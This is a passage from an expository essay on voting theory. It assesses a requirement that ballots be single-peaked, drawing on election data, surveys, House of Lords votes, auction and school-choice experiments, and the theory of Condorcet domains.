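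*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for swaps that works when few are needed. The method uses the fact that every profile that is not single-peaked contains one of two patterns. In the first, three voters each rank a different one of the same three alternatives last. In the second, two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders, but both prefer some fourth alternative to the middle one of the three, as with "d, a, b, c" and "d, c, b, a". Each pattern consists of six comparisons, and removing it requires reversing at least one of them. The method finds a pattern, tries reversing each of the six comparisons, and repeats until no pattern remains or it runs out of swaps.

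If ten swaps are enough, there are at most about 60 million sequences to explore, but each further swap multiplies that maximum by six. When Faliszewski and colleagues timed this approach on a related kind of structure, it was even slower than trying every arrangement of the candidates.

They also simulated elections with eight candidates and 96 voters, 1,000 for each way of generating preferences, and computed the fewest swaps needed to make the ballots single-peaked on the best axis. When voters and candidates are random points on a line and voters prefer nearer candidates, no swaps are needed. When they are random points on a square, the average ballot needs 2.8 swaps, which reverses a tenth of its 28 pairs. The average rises to 4.3 swaps in five dimensions and 7.0 when rankings are random. An axis fixed in advance would take about 8 swaps per random ballot, so choosing the best axis saves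 only about one.

If politics had two independent dimensions, such as economic and social policy, many voters would be unable to report their true ranking, even if everyone judged the candidates by policy alone.

In a further simulation, Faliszewski and colleagues replaced each election with its nearest single-peaked one. Under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule (which scores candidates by their pairwise victories), at least one original winner still won in half of the elections or more. This happened more often when the original election was more structured. These results are a best case for the requirement because they assume that the organiser finds the best axis and voters change their ballots as little as possible.

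### Ballots from real elections

Elkind and colleagues, citing a 2017 description of PrefLib, report that this public library of preference data contains no single-peaked profile of complete rankings without ties. But an election in which 9,999 of 10,000 voters fit the same axis would not count as single-peaked either, even though requiring single-peaked reports would force only one voter to misreport.

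In 2013, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier tested how close two sets of ranked ballots from Irish elections were to being single-peaked. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* reports that they found both sets far from single-peaked but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. Elkind and colleagues add that they reached this result by allowing a few candidates to be dropped from each voter's ranking.

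Preferences that are single-peaked in two dimensions can still produce majority cycles, so a good two-dimensional fit does not help an organiser who wants to avoid them. Elkind and colleagues prove that, on one definition, every profile with up to four alternatives is single-peaked in two dimensions, including the three-voter cycle. The Irish voters may well have judged their candidates in an orderly way, but a single axis would have misrepresented many of them.

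The 2026 study by Faliszewski and colleagues also covers PrefLib. Of its 3,685 elections with complete rankings of three to fifteen candidates, they could compute distances for 3,102 within an hour each. For each election, they determined whether it is closest to being single-peaked or to some form of group-separability. A profile is group-separable if every set of candidates can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks all of one part above all of the other. Group-separability also prevents Condorcet cycles when the number of voters is odd.

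Most rankings from sports events were closest to group-separability. Rankings from charts were closest to single-peakedness much more often, as were about half of the elections from experiments. An election can be closer to single-peakedness than to the other structures and still be far from it. One collection supplies 2,710 of the elections, so the overall totals are a poor guide to voting in general.

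### What surveys show about policy preferences

Rankings of candidates stray from a single axis, probably because candidates differ in many ways. Rankings of policies on one issue should fit an axis better, and a survey can test this. Suppose it asks people whether they would raise the minimum wage to 9 dollars, to 10, and so on up to 15. Anyone who says yes to 15 but no to 14 prefers 15 to the current minimum and the current minimum to 14. They rank 14 below both a lower and a higher level, which no single-peaked ranking does.

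Anthony Fowler, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, discusses a study he wrote with five colleagues in the Niskanen Center interview *Moderate voters matter* (2023). One of their surveys asked the same people about several minimum-wage levels, and the team used the answers to validate a method that sorts respondents by their answers to many policy questions. The views of about three quarters of respondents fitted a single left-right dimension well. About a fifth gave meaningful answers that did not fit, and perhaps one in twenty seemed to answer at random.

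Fowler's figures do not establish that the requirement would constrain a quarter of American voters. Someone who is far to the left on wages and far to the right on abortion can have single-peaked preferences on each issue separately, and so could report honestly in a vote on the minimum wage but might have to misreport in an election between candidates who differ on both issues. Some of the other three quarters might also have to misreport, because a good statistical fit across many yes-or-no questions allows for some answers that go the other way, and one such departure can be enough to make a full ranking unacceptable. The figures do suggest that, in an election between candidates, the voters who don't fit are too numerous to dismiss as rare exceptions.

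Even a single issue can produce preferences with two peaks. When Americans think current policy is failing to solve a problem, and there are credible proposals to the left and right of that policy, many of them prefer either proposal to the moderate status quo because they want the government to do something. National surveys designed to detect such preferences found them less often on issues where people disagree about the goal, and more often after events had made a problem seem more serious.

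When the status quo lies between a liberal and a conservative reform, these voters rank it last. Under the ballot requirement, the status quo, like the unpopular centrist, would still win unless more than half of voters ranked one of the reforms first. The requirement would therefore favour existing policy when the public most wants to change it.

### The House of Lords votes of 2003

On 4 February 2003, the House of Commons voted on how much of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, should be elected. According to the Ministry of Justice's *An Elected Second Chamber* (2008), MPs had free votes, in which parties leave the decision to their members, on seven options. These included an all-appointed chamber and chambers with 60, 80 and 100 per cent of members elected. Percentages have an obvious order, which MPs can be expected to understand.

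MPs voted yes or no on each option separately rather than ranking them, and none of the seven passed. McLean, Spirling and Russell (2003) therefore called their article on the votes *None of the Above*. The all-appointed chamber lost by the widest margin, 245 to 323, and the 80 per cent elected chamber by the narrowest, 281 to 284. The latter would have passed if two MPs had switched from no to yes. On that option, Labour MPs divided 151 to 195, Conservatives 73 to 75 and Liberal Democrats 47 to 3, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords Reform* (2003), a record of the vote. Ninety MPs were absent, including the prime minister, Tony Blair.

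Two days later, the Liberal Democrat MP Paul Tyler proposed a motion, *Conservative Members And Lords Reform* (Tyler 2003), about the Conservative MPs for Cotswold, Old Bexley and Sidcup, Beverley and Holderness, and Tunbridge Wells. All four had voted for 100 per cent and for 60 per cent, but not for 80 per cent, their party's official policy. According to the motion, the 80 per cent option would have passed with their support. This is correct whether they had abstained or voted against it. Four extra votes in favour would have made the result 285 to 284, and four changes of side would have made it 285 to 280.

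If each vote was a sincere comparison with leaving the Lords as it was, these four MPs did not have single-peaked preferences. They preferred a chamber that was 60 or 100 per cent elected to the existing one, but not one that was 80 per cent elected, so they ranked 80 per cent below the options on either side of it. An MP might think, for example, that a fully elected chamber is the most democratic and that 40 per cent is a useful share of appointed experts, but that 20 per cent is too few to be useful and still enough to weaken the chamber's claim to be democratic.

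However, the votes may not have been sincere. Because the Commons voted on one option at a time, MPs had reason to consider which options were still to come and which were likely to pass. Suppose an MP liked 60 per cent best and expected a later vote on it. Approving 80 per cent first might have settled the matter, so the MP had reason to vote against it even if they preferred it to the existing chamber. The same MP could safely vote for 100 per cent if it seemed certain to fail, and so be recorded as supporting elections. An MP who opposed all reform but wanted to look like a reformer could also vote for options they expected to fail and against the one that might pass. Either MP could have had single-peaked preferences.

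A similar pattern appeared on a larger scale four years later, in March 2007, when the Commons voted again and approved a fully elected chamber by 337 to 224 and an 80 per cent elected one by 305 to 267. If preferences are single-peaked, everyone who prefers a fully elected chamber to an unelected one must also prefer an 80 per cent elected chamber to an unelected one, because 80 lies between 0 and 100. Yet the 80 per cent option received 32 fewer votes in favour, so at least 32 MPs supported 100 per cent without supporting 80. Absence is unlikely to explain all of this, because more MPs voted on the 80 per cent option than on full election. Supporters of full election had a motive to vote against 80 per cent as a rival, and opponents of reform had one to support whichever version they thought least likely to become law.

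Most of these MPs seem more likely to have voted tactically than sincerely, since the procedure gave them clear reasons to, but yes-or-no votes can't show which they did. The ballot requirement would have forced the four MPs of 2003 to misreport if they sincerely ranked 80 per cent below both 60 and 100. But if they were voting tactically, ranked single-peaked ballots and a majority count would have left them no reason to do so.

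The failure of all seven options is not evidence against single-peakedness. Suppose three MPs have single-peaked rankings with peaks at 0, 60 and 100 per cent, and each approves only of their favourite. No option then gets more than one of the three votes, so all seven fail. If the MPs had submitted their rankings instead, 60 per cent would have won as the median peak. The Commons could have avoided rejecting every option by holding a single ranked vote, whether or not MPs were required to report single-peaked preferences.

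### How often majorities cycle

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) propose a new way to settle cycles and test it on a large collection of ranked ballots. This required them to check how often a Condorcet winner existed.

| Ballots | Contests | Average number of voters | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
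| Australian elections | 328 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The average for the online polls covers only polls that had a Condorcet winner. Of the American contests, 28 chose officers of the American Psychological Association and the rest were elections to public office. Across the first three rows, 16 of 1,936 elections, or about one in 120, had no Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues cite several older studies, going back to 1970, that also suggest cycles are rare in real elections.

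One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The other was a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, where five candidates stood and the leading three formed a cycle. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Both cities used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, so officials could declare a winner without checking for a cycle.

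The figure for the online polls, which looks very different, probably overstates how often small groups cycle, because a contest also lacks a Condorcet winner when two leading alternatives tie. Ties are common in groups of a few dozen, and the ballot requirement does not prevent them when the number of voters is even. But real cycles are also more likely in small groups, because their majorities are smaller and a few unusual rankings can more easily overturn them.

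In other ways, the table understates what the requirement could prevent. It counts only contests without an overall winner, but majorities can also cycle among the losing candidates, which matters if the group needs a complete ranking. The elections also do not show how often voters would misreport their preferences to create false cycles if they had a reason to. The public elections mostly used instant-runoff voting or similar systems, under which a cycle does not itself affect the result. A group that elected the Condorcet winner and had a known way of settling cycles might see more of them.

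### Comparing the two frequencies

A group can be far from single-peaked and still have a Condorcet winner. Lackner and Lackner quote a formula by William Gehrlein for the probability of a Condorcet winner when there are three candidates and every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. For an odd number of voters n, it is

15(n + 3)² / (16(n + 2)(n + 4)).

With 25 voters this gives 93.9 per cent, and with 101 voters 93.8 per cent. A profile is single-peaked if some candidate is never ranked last. On the same assumption, the probability of this is 6.8 per cent with 25 voters and 0.5 per cent with 101. As the group grows, single-peaked profiles become very rare, while the chance of a cycle stays at about 6 per cent. Real elections cycle less often, although they usually have more than three candidates.

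The proof of Black's theorem helps explain why. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, with y in the middle of the axis, voters who rank z above x and x above y don't fit the axis. If 60 per cent of voters rank z above x and 55 per cent rank x above y, at least 15 per cent must do both. If only 5 per cent of voters don't fit the axis, those two majorities can add up to at most 105 per cent, so they average at most 52.5 per cent. A cycle therefore needs some voters who don't fit, and the fewer there are, the closer those two contests have to be.

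Majorities can cycle even when almost all voters have single-peaked preferences. In Minneapolis, if every voter had ranked all three leading candidates, margins of 15, 73 and 225 votes could have formed a cycle with only 44 of roughly 10,000 voters holding preferences that were not single-peaked on the order of candidates that fits the most voters. The real number was probably much larger, but in most elections with just as many such voters, at least one leading candidate wins comfortably.

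For elections to public office, the comparison counts against the requirement. In about one election in 120, there was no Condorcet winner and the requirement would have produced one. In the others, it would mainly have affected voters whose rankings don't fit the axis, and Fowler's figures suggest these could be a substantial minority. Some of their forced misreports would not have changed the result, but others could have replaced a true Condorcet winner with another candidate, as in the example of the unpopular centrist.

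Votes on budgets and other quantities should have fewer voters whose preferences are not single-peaked, so the requirement would do less harm there. But having fewer such voters also makes true cycles unlikely, except where the contests are nearly tied. The requirement would therefore help mostly in other ways, such as by shortening questionnaires and protecting against false cycles.

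## What auctions and school admissions show about limited reports

Voting is one of several procedures in which an organiser limits what people may report. In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles as well as single items, but the auctioneer often forbids bids on some bundles. Conitzer compares the ballot requirement to this restriction, and adds that such an auction "presumably" still gives better results than a separate auction for each item. He gives no evidence for this, but economists have tested limited reports in auctions, school admissions and course allocation.

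### Bidding on bundles

Suppose a government is selling two radio licences, East and West. One company values the pair at 10 million dollars but either licence alone at 2 million. A second company values East at 4 million, and a third values West at 4 million. The licences are worth most if the first company gets both.

In separate auctions, the first company has to bid more than 4 million for each licence. If it wins East for 5 million and then loses West to a rival who bids more than expected, it has paid 5 million for something worth 2 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. A cautious company might bid too little and lose both licences. In a combinatorial auction, the first company can bid 9 million for the pair and either win both or pay nothing.

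Suppose there is also a third licence, North, and the auctioneer accepts bids on East and West together but not on West and North together. A company that wants West and North faces the exposure problem again, but the first company is still protected. So an auction that allows only some bundles can easily be better than separate auctions.

That comparison gives little support to the ballot requirement, though. Without the requirement, voters could submit any ranking, so the equivalent question for auctions is whether limiting bidders' choice of bundles works better than letting them choose freely.

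### Preset packages in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Ledyard (2007), in *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding*, tested this for the Federal Communications Commission, which sells radio licences in the United States. In each auction, seven people bid for 18 licences. One national bidder could use any of twelve licences, and six regional bidders each wanted four neighbouring licences from those twelve and two of the remaining six. Licences were worth more in combination. For example, holding two raised the value of each by 20 per cent, and holding all twelve raised it by 220 per cent.

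In one format, people could bid only on single licences. In another, they could also bid on any package they put together themselves. In the third, the only packages were a national one of twelve licences and three non-overlapping regional ones of four. These preset packages suited only half of the regional bidders. The experiment had 20 sessions, each with six auctions for real money.

| What people could bid on | Efficiency | Revenue | Unsold licences, out of 18 |
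|---|---|---|---|
| Single licences only | 85.1% | 65.6% | 2.1 |
| Any package | 89.7% | 70.8% | 1.0 |
| Preset packages | 92.9–94.0% | 76.5–77.9% | almost none |

Efficiency here is the total value of the licences to their winners, as a percentage of the highest total possible. Revenue is a percentage of the same maximum. The ranges cover two versions of the preset packages, each suited to different bidders. Preset packages did significantly better than free ones on both measures, which surprised Goeree and colleagues.

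Free packages did worse because they tended to overlap. If one regional bidder bids on licences A to D and a neighbour bids on C to F, they cannot both win, and the national bidder can more easily outbid the remaining bidders. In rounds when the national bidder was winning nothing, the regional bidders together held all twelve licences 10 per cent of the time with free packages, whereas with preset packages they held eleven or twelve more than 95 per cent of the time.

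Preset packages also make the winning bids easier to find. The auctioneer compares the best bid on each regional package with the sum of the best bids on its four licences, and then compares the total for the three regions with the best national bid. *Hierarchical package bidding* (Goeree and Holt, 2010) calls a format of this kind a "paper & pencil" auction. When bidders can form their own packages, finding the winning bids is NP-hard.

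This experiment supports the analogy better than Conitzer's comparison does. Preset packages fit together, much as single-peaked ballots always combine into a majority order, and the auction worked better even though half of the regional bidders could not bid on the package they wanted. But the advantage came from solving a problem specific to several small bidders competing against one large one. Goeree and colleagues expect the regional bidders to coordinate more easily if nobody wants the national package. They also warn that bids and revenue would probably fall if the preset packages suited nobody. Choosing an axis that few voters' rankings fit would be a similar mistake.

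### When a limit creates new equilibria

In *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, the economist Paul Milgrom (2010) developed a more general way to judge such limits. He considers an organiser who restricts which reports are allowed but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. The restriction can remove an equilibrium by forbidding a report that the equilibrium depends on. It can also create an equilibrium by forbidding a report that someone would have used to get a better result.

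Restricting reports creates no new equilibria if the restriction satisfies Milgrom's outcome closure condition. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, state the condition in terms of payoffs: as long as everyone else makes permitted reports, each person has a permitted report at least as good for them as any forbidden one. To see why this is enough, suppose some permitted reports form an equilibrium under the restriction, but one person could gain by switching to a forbidden report. By the condition, that person could also gain by switching to some permitted report, so the original reports were not an equilibrium under the restriction.

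A restriction that meets the condition therefore cannot make the worst equilibrium worse. Perez-Richet proves a converse in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms*. If someone can reach an outcome, or come close to it, only with a forbidden report, then the restriction creates a new equilibrium for some preferences.

Such a restriction can also remove bad equilibria. When a search engine sells several advertising positions on a page, it can ask each advertiser for one bid or for a separate bid on each position. With separate bids, there is an equilibrium in which the search engine earns nothing. Asking for one bid eliminates that equilibrium without adding any others.

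However, a restriction that meets the condition can still remove good equilibria, and people may need to know a lot about each other to reach the ones that remain. Milgrom (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, gives the example of an auction in which bidders pay what they bid and can bid only on single items. It meets the condition when compared with an auction that also allows package bids. If the others bid only on single items, a package bid wins only by exceeding the sum of their bids, and separate bids could win the same items at the same total price. In the East and West example, the first company could bid slightly more than 4 million for each licence, but it has to know its rivals' bids to do this safely. In the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, where bidders did not know each other's valuations, the format with only single-licence bids did worst, although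 its rules differed from those in Milgrom's example in other ways.

### The condition applied to single-peaked ballots

Suppose a group uses majority voting, with a separate rule for settling cycles, and all voters but one submit single-peaked ballots. If the total number of voters is odd, the remaining voter can, as before, use a permitted ballot to elect anything from L to R, the middle two of the others' peaks. A forbidden ballot can't make an alternative outside this range the Condorcet winner, because a majority would still prefer L to anything on its left and R to anything on its right. So a forbidden ballot must create a cycle to elect an alternative that no permitted ballot could.

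In the earlier example, voter 3 gains from the false ballot "x, z, y" when it is allowed, so the honest profile is an equilibrium only under the requirement. The requirement fails Milgrom's condition and creates a new equilibrium, but that equilibrium is the honest profile, and the organiser restricts ballots to create it.

The condition can also fail because the restriction rules out an honest ballot. Take the three voters of Condorcet's cycle again, and suppose the group settles it in favour of c. With open ballots, voter 3, who ranks "c, a, b", can report honestly and get c. If ballots must be single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, voter 3 can elect only a or b, the other two voters' peaks, and does best by reporting "a, b, c", which elects a. If the other two report honestly, this is an equilibrium, but only because the organiser has forbidden voter 3's true ranking.

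Milgrom's condition doesn't distinguish between these cases. It always holds if the organiser elects the median of the voters' first choices, because every forbidden ballot has the same first choice as some permitted one.

### Short lists in school admissions

School admissions offer evidence on how people react when a limit makes honesty unsafe. Many cities ask families to rank schools but cap the length of the list. When *Constrained School Choice* (Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn, 2009) described New York's system, the city had about 500 school programmes and families could list at most 12.

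In one common procedure, each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next school. This continues until no school rejects anyone. If students can list every school, honesty is a dominant strategy. If they can list only a few, a student who names only popular schools may end up with no place. Haeringer and Klijn showed in earlier theoretical work that students limited to short lists have no dominant strategy, although they never gain by listing their chosen schools out of their true order of preference.

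Short lists nevertheless meet Milgrom's condition. If some long list would get a student into a school, a list naming only that school would too. Otherwise, a student who wanted only that school could gain by submitting the long list, which is impossible when honesty is a dominant strategy. However, it is hard for students to know which school to name.

Calsamiglia and colleagues tested the effect of short lists on 864 students in Barcelona. In each session, 36 subjects competed for 36 places at seven schools, and each knew only their own payoffs, which were at most 16 euros. Under this procedure, each subject's district school was certain to admit them if they applied. Anyone without a place received only a 3-euro participation fee. Some groups could list all seven schools and others at most three. One set of payoffs made most subjects want the same few small schools, and the other was random.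 The table shows the results for the procedure just described.

| | Similar payoffs, seven schools | Similar payoffs, three schools | Random payoffs, seven schools | Random payoffs, three schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest list, down to the district school or the limit | 58.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 18.1% |
| Chosen schools in their true order | 73.6% | 95.8% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| District school moved into the top three, among subjects who truly ranked it lower | 11.9% | 90.5% | 18.2% | 88.6% |
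| Average payoff in euros | 11.51 | 10.88 | 13.08 | 12.11 |

The short list made far more people misreport and lowered the average payoff by 5 to 7 per cent. Most subjects at risk protected themselves by listing their district school. They also made fewer plain mistakes in ordering their schools. Calsamiglia and colleagues suggest that the risk of getting no place may have made them think harder.

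If an organiser forbids some voters' true rankings, those voters might likewise choose a ballot that protects them over the one closest to the truth. But a subject in Barcelona could secure a place without guessing what anyone else would do. Voters who want to defeat the unpopular centrist can't do this, because their best ballot depends on which camp gives way.

The limit also affected subjects who had no reason to respond to it. Even with a short list, honesty was still a dominant strategy for subjects whose district school was among their three favourites. Yet the share of them who were honest fell from 77 to 57 per cent with similar payoffs and from 57 to 36 per cent with random ones. Each group had only about 30 people, but the result suggests that some single-peaked voters might also misreport under the ballot requirement, even though they could safely be honest.

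These results may be a poor guide to voting for two reasons. A short list leaves schools out, but applicants can still rank the schools on it truthfully, so the misreports in Barcelona were strategic rather than forced. The experiment also heavily penalized participants who ended up without a place, whereas real school systems usually let unplaced students apply again to schools with vacancies.

### Reporting preferences over course schedules

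Sometimes a full report is impractical. A student choosing five courses out of 25 has 53,130 possible schedules, far too many to rank. In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), Eric Budish and Judd Kessler studied a mechanism that instead uses scores students give to courses. The mechanism gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which the courses they can afford roughly match the places available.

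In most market experiments, researchers tell subjects what each outcome is worth to them. Budish and Kessler instead used subjects' real preferences to test a new mechanism for assigning courses, asking them to choose between pairs of schedules. Subjects preferred the schedules they got from the new mechanism to those from the existing one, an auction in which students bid points for courses, and the new mechanism also reduced envy. The experiment helped persuade the Wharton School, a business school, to adopt the new mechanism.

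So a mechanism can work well without complete or perfectly accurate reports. But reporting mistakes still did meaningful harm, and the students found it harder to say how much they liked something than which of two things they preferred. That difficulty favours ranked ballots, which need only an order. It doesn't favour requiring the order to be single-peaked, because the students were trying to report their real preferences, while the requirement makes some voters report preferences they don't have.

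### Where voting differs

A bidder who can't bid on their favourite package can bid on single licences or stay out of the auction at no cost. Bidders pay only for what they win, but a voter who abstains is still bound by the result. One who votes may even help elect their last choice, as supporters of a and c do in the example of the unpopular centrist.

Forbidding some bids also leaves information out, whereas forbidding some rankings leads voters to report false information. An auctioneer who forbids bids on West and North together learns nothing about what that pair is worth to anyone. If an organiser forbids the ranking "a, c, b", a voter who holds it submits a different ranking, and the organiser counts the false comparisons in it as if they were true.

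Money also makes the losses from a restriction easier to measure. Goeree and colleagues assigned each licence a value in money, so they could weigh one bidder's loss against another's gain and calculate that preset packages achieved about 93 per cent of the possible value. Rankings don't show the size of gains or losses. Voters who rank b last may find it slightly worse than their second choice or completely unacceptable.

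No published experiment appears to have given single-peaked ballots to voters whose true rankings are not single-peaked, although one may have gone unnoticed. Existing methods would make such an experiment fairly simple. Researchers could pay five subjects according to the rankings in the example of the unpopular centrist and compare the winners under open and restricted ballots. They could also use real preferences, as Budish and Kessler did, by asking people to vote on a real question with both kinds of ballot and then choose between the two results.

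## Looser ballots and other ways to avoid or settle cycles

Requiring single-peaked ballots is one way to get a clear majority result. An organiser can also accept a different set of rankings, accept every ranking and settle any cycles, or try to make cycles unlikely before anyone votes. Several of these options let every voter report honestly.

### Other sets of rankings that never cycle

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when an odd number of voters choose their ballots from it. The single-peaked rankings on an axis form one such set. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1966 how to recognise the others. Of any three alternatives, at least one must never come first among the three, never come in the middle, or never come last. In the single-peaked set, the alternative between the other two on the axis never comes last.

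Sen's test works for the same reason as Black's theorem. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, any two of these majorities share a voter. So one voter ranks the three "a, b, c", another "b, c, a" and another "c, a, b". Together, these voters put every alternative in every place, so the cycle can't occur if there is a place where no voter puts one of the alternatives.

With three alternatives, there are nine ways to bar one alternative from one place in the ranking, and each leaves four of the six possible rankings. The organiser can choose the restriction that suits the voters. In the example of the unpopular centrist, the voters' rankings are "a, c, b", "c, a, b" and "b, a, c", none of which puts b in the middle. If the organiser bars b from the middle place instead of the last, all five voters can report honestly, and a wins. This restriction suits a candidate whom voters rank either first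 or last, but the organiser has to know before the vote that b is such a candidate.

With more alternatives, some Condorcet domains are larger than the single-peaked set. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was conjectured to be impossible in 1978. Counterexamples appeared in 1984, but another author made the same conjecture in 1992, and Peter Fishburn then found a general way to build larger sets. His scheme numbers the alternatives along an axis. Among any three alternatives, the middle one on the axis may not be ranked last if its number is even, or first if its number is odd.

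| Alternatives | Single-peaked rankings | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

*The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives* (2023) used a supercomputer to prove that such a domain can contain at most 224 rankings. Nobody knows the maximum for nine or more alternatives. Karpov and colleagues found their records by overlapping two copies of a large set and searching only for the restrictions that the copies left open. For ten alternatives, their set still excludes more than 99.9 per cent of all possible rankings.

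According to *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025), no larger Condorcet domain contains the whole single-peaked set, so an organiser who adds any ranking to that set makes cycles possible. Suppose the axis is a, b, c, d and the organiser also accepts "a, b, d, c". Three voters could then submit "a, b, d, c", "d, c, b, a" and "c, b, a, d". In that case b beats d, d beats c and c beats b.

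The organiser can accept nine rankings instead of eight by dropping "d, c, b, a" from the single-peaked ones and adding "a, b, d, c" and "b, a, d, c". But "d, c, b, a" was the only accepted ranking with d first, and without it d can never win. To win, d would have to beat both b and c by a majority. Those two majorities would share at least one voter, who would have to rank d above both b and c, and no accepted ballot does that.

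The record sets have the same defect on a larger scale. In the largest set for eight alternatives, voters can put only four of them first, and in the new sets for twenty, only five or six. When a Condorcet domain can't be enlarged, the majority order of its ballots is always one of its own rankings, so an alternative that no voter may put first can't win. These sets allow more rankings, but they are a poor choice for an organiser who wants every alternative to be able to win.

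### What singles out the single-peaked set

Puppe (2016) showed in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* that the rankings in a Condorcet domain are all single-peaked on one axis if the domain meets three conditions. Every alternative must come first in at least one ranking. The domain must include two rankings that are exact opposites, either of which gives the axis. It must also be connected, meaning that one can turn any ranking in the domain into any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time, without leaving the domain.

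The theorem fails if any condition is missing. The set of nine rankings above is connected and includes two opposites, "a, b, d, c" and "c, d, b, a", but none of its rankings puts d first. Another of Puppe's examples isn't connected. Suppose a and b belong to one party, c and d belong to another, and every voter ranks both members of one party above both members of the other. This allows eight rankings, as many as the single-peaked set, and every candidate can come first. But a voter can't move from "a, b, c, d" to "c, d, a, b" by small steps without passing through a ranking that mixes the parties.

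Puppe offers the result as a conditional defence of single-peakedness for theorists who want to assume that majorities never cycle. It gives less support to an organiser designing a ballot. The condition on first places is hard to give up, because an alternative that can't be ranked first can't win. But connectedness describes a society in which opinions vary gradually, and an organiser has no obvious reason to insist on it if the voters think in terms of parties.

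An organiser might care more about how much voters have to change their rankings. Some sets of rankings that aren't connected do much better on that measure. For one of them, which theorists call the caterpillar, the organiser lists the candidates in a fixed order. Each voter ranks the first candidate either above or below all the others, then does the same with the second candidate among those that remain, and so on. Cycles can't occur, because among any three candidates, the one listed earliest is never ranked in the middle.

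For eight candidates, the caterpillar set has 128 rankings, the same number as the single-peaked set. Faliszewski and colleagues calculated that, averaged over all possible rankings, the nearest caterpillar ballot reverses 5.4 of the 28 pairs of candidates, compared with 8.0 for the nearest single-peaked ballot. The largest Condorcet domain has 224 rankings, but its average is 7.9 pairs, hardly better than the single-peaked set. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, then compared all 256,895 essentially different six-candidate Condorcet domains that can't be enlarged. The size of a domain was only weakly related to how close its nearest ballot was on average, and the caterpillar came closest of all.

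These averages again treat all rankings as equally likely, which makes the caterpillar look better than it would be for a vote on a quantity. Suppose the housemates are choosing among 17, 20 and 23 degrees, and 17 is first on the list. Nobody may then rank 17 between the other two, so a housemate whose ranking is "20, 17, 23" has to misreport, even though that ranking is single-peaked.

### Trees and circles

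The organiser can accept many more rankings if the group needs only a Condorcet winner rather than a full majority order. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that, with an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists if the alternatives form a tree and preferences are single-peaked on it. A tree is a network without loops, such as a road that branches. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if the voter's top two alternatives are directly linked, the top three form one connected piece, and so on down the ranking.

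Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. For each pair of alternatives linked in the tree, draw an arrow from the majority loser to the majority winner. The tree has no loops, so following the arrows must eventually lead to an alternative c that beats all its neighbours. Take any alternative d farther away, and let x be c's neighbour on the way to d. More than half of the voters prefer c to x. Since x lies between c and d, none of these voters can rank x last of the three, so they all prefer x to d and therefore c to d.

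The guarantee covers only the winner. If x is linked to a, b and c, three voters can all put x first and rank the others "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b". Then x wins, but if x drops out, the majority preferences among a, b and c form a cycle. Demange proved that such cycles can occur on every tree with a branch.

The most permissive tree is a star, in which every other alternative is linked only to a central one. A ranking fits the star if it puts the central alternative first or second. With ten alternatives, the star allows 725,760 rankings, a fifth of the total, compared with 512 on an axis.

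The star requires only small changes to most rankings, but nearly all of them help the centre, which gives it a large advantage. On an accepted ballot, only the voter's favourite can rank above the centre, so the centre wins unless more than half of the voters put the same other alternative first. An organiser who puts the status quo at the centre in effect keeps it unless a majority agrees on one replacement. Like the unpopular centrist, the centre can win even if most voters truly rank it last.

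Elkind and colleagues suggest a more moderate tree for politics. It keeps the left-right axis in the middle but forks at the ends, so voters can, for example, rank an environmentalist party and a women's-rights party in either order. This helps when an organiser can place the moderate parties on the axis but has no good reason to rate one radical party as more extreme than another.

Alternatives can also form a circle, as the hours of the day do when people in different time zones schedule a call. Each voter cuts the circle somewhere and has single-peaked preferences on the resulting line. Preferences with a dip fit the circle as well as those with a peak, so both dog owners and people who dislike dogs could report honestly about the dog park. But with three alternatives, all six rankings fit the circle, including those of the three-voter cycle. Elkind and colleagues report that, in general,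 ballots from a circle can produce any pattern of majority wins and losses, and that only dictatorial rules are strategy-proof if every alternative can win.

The table compares these options for eight alternatives. The third column gives the average number of pairs, out of 28, that a voter must reverse to submit the nearest accepted ballot, assuming all rankings are equally likely.

| Accepted rankings | Number | Pairs reversed | Guarantee with an odd number of voters |
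|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on an axis | 128 | 8.0 | full majority order |
| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 7.9 | full majority order |
| Caterpillar | 128 | 5.4 | full majority order |
| Axis with a fork at each end | 496 | 6.7 | Condorcet winner |
| Star | 10,080 | 2.6 | Condorcet winner |
| Circle | 512 | 5.5 | none |

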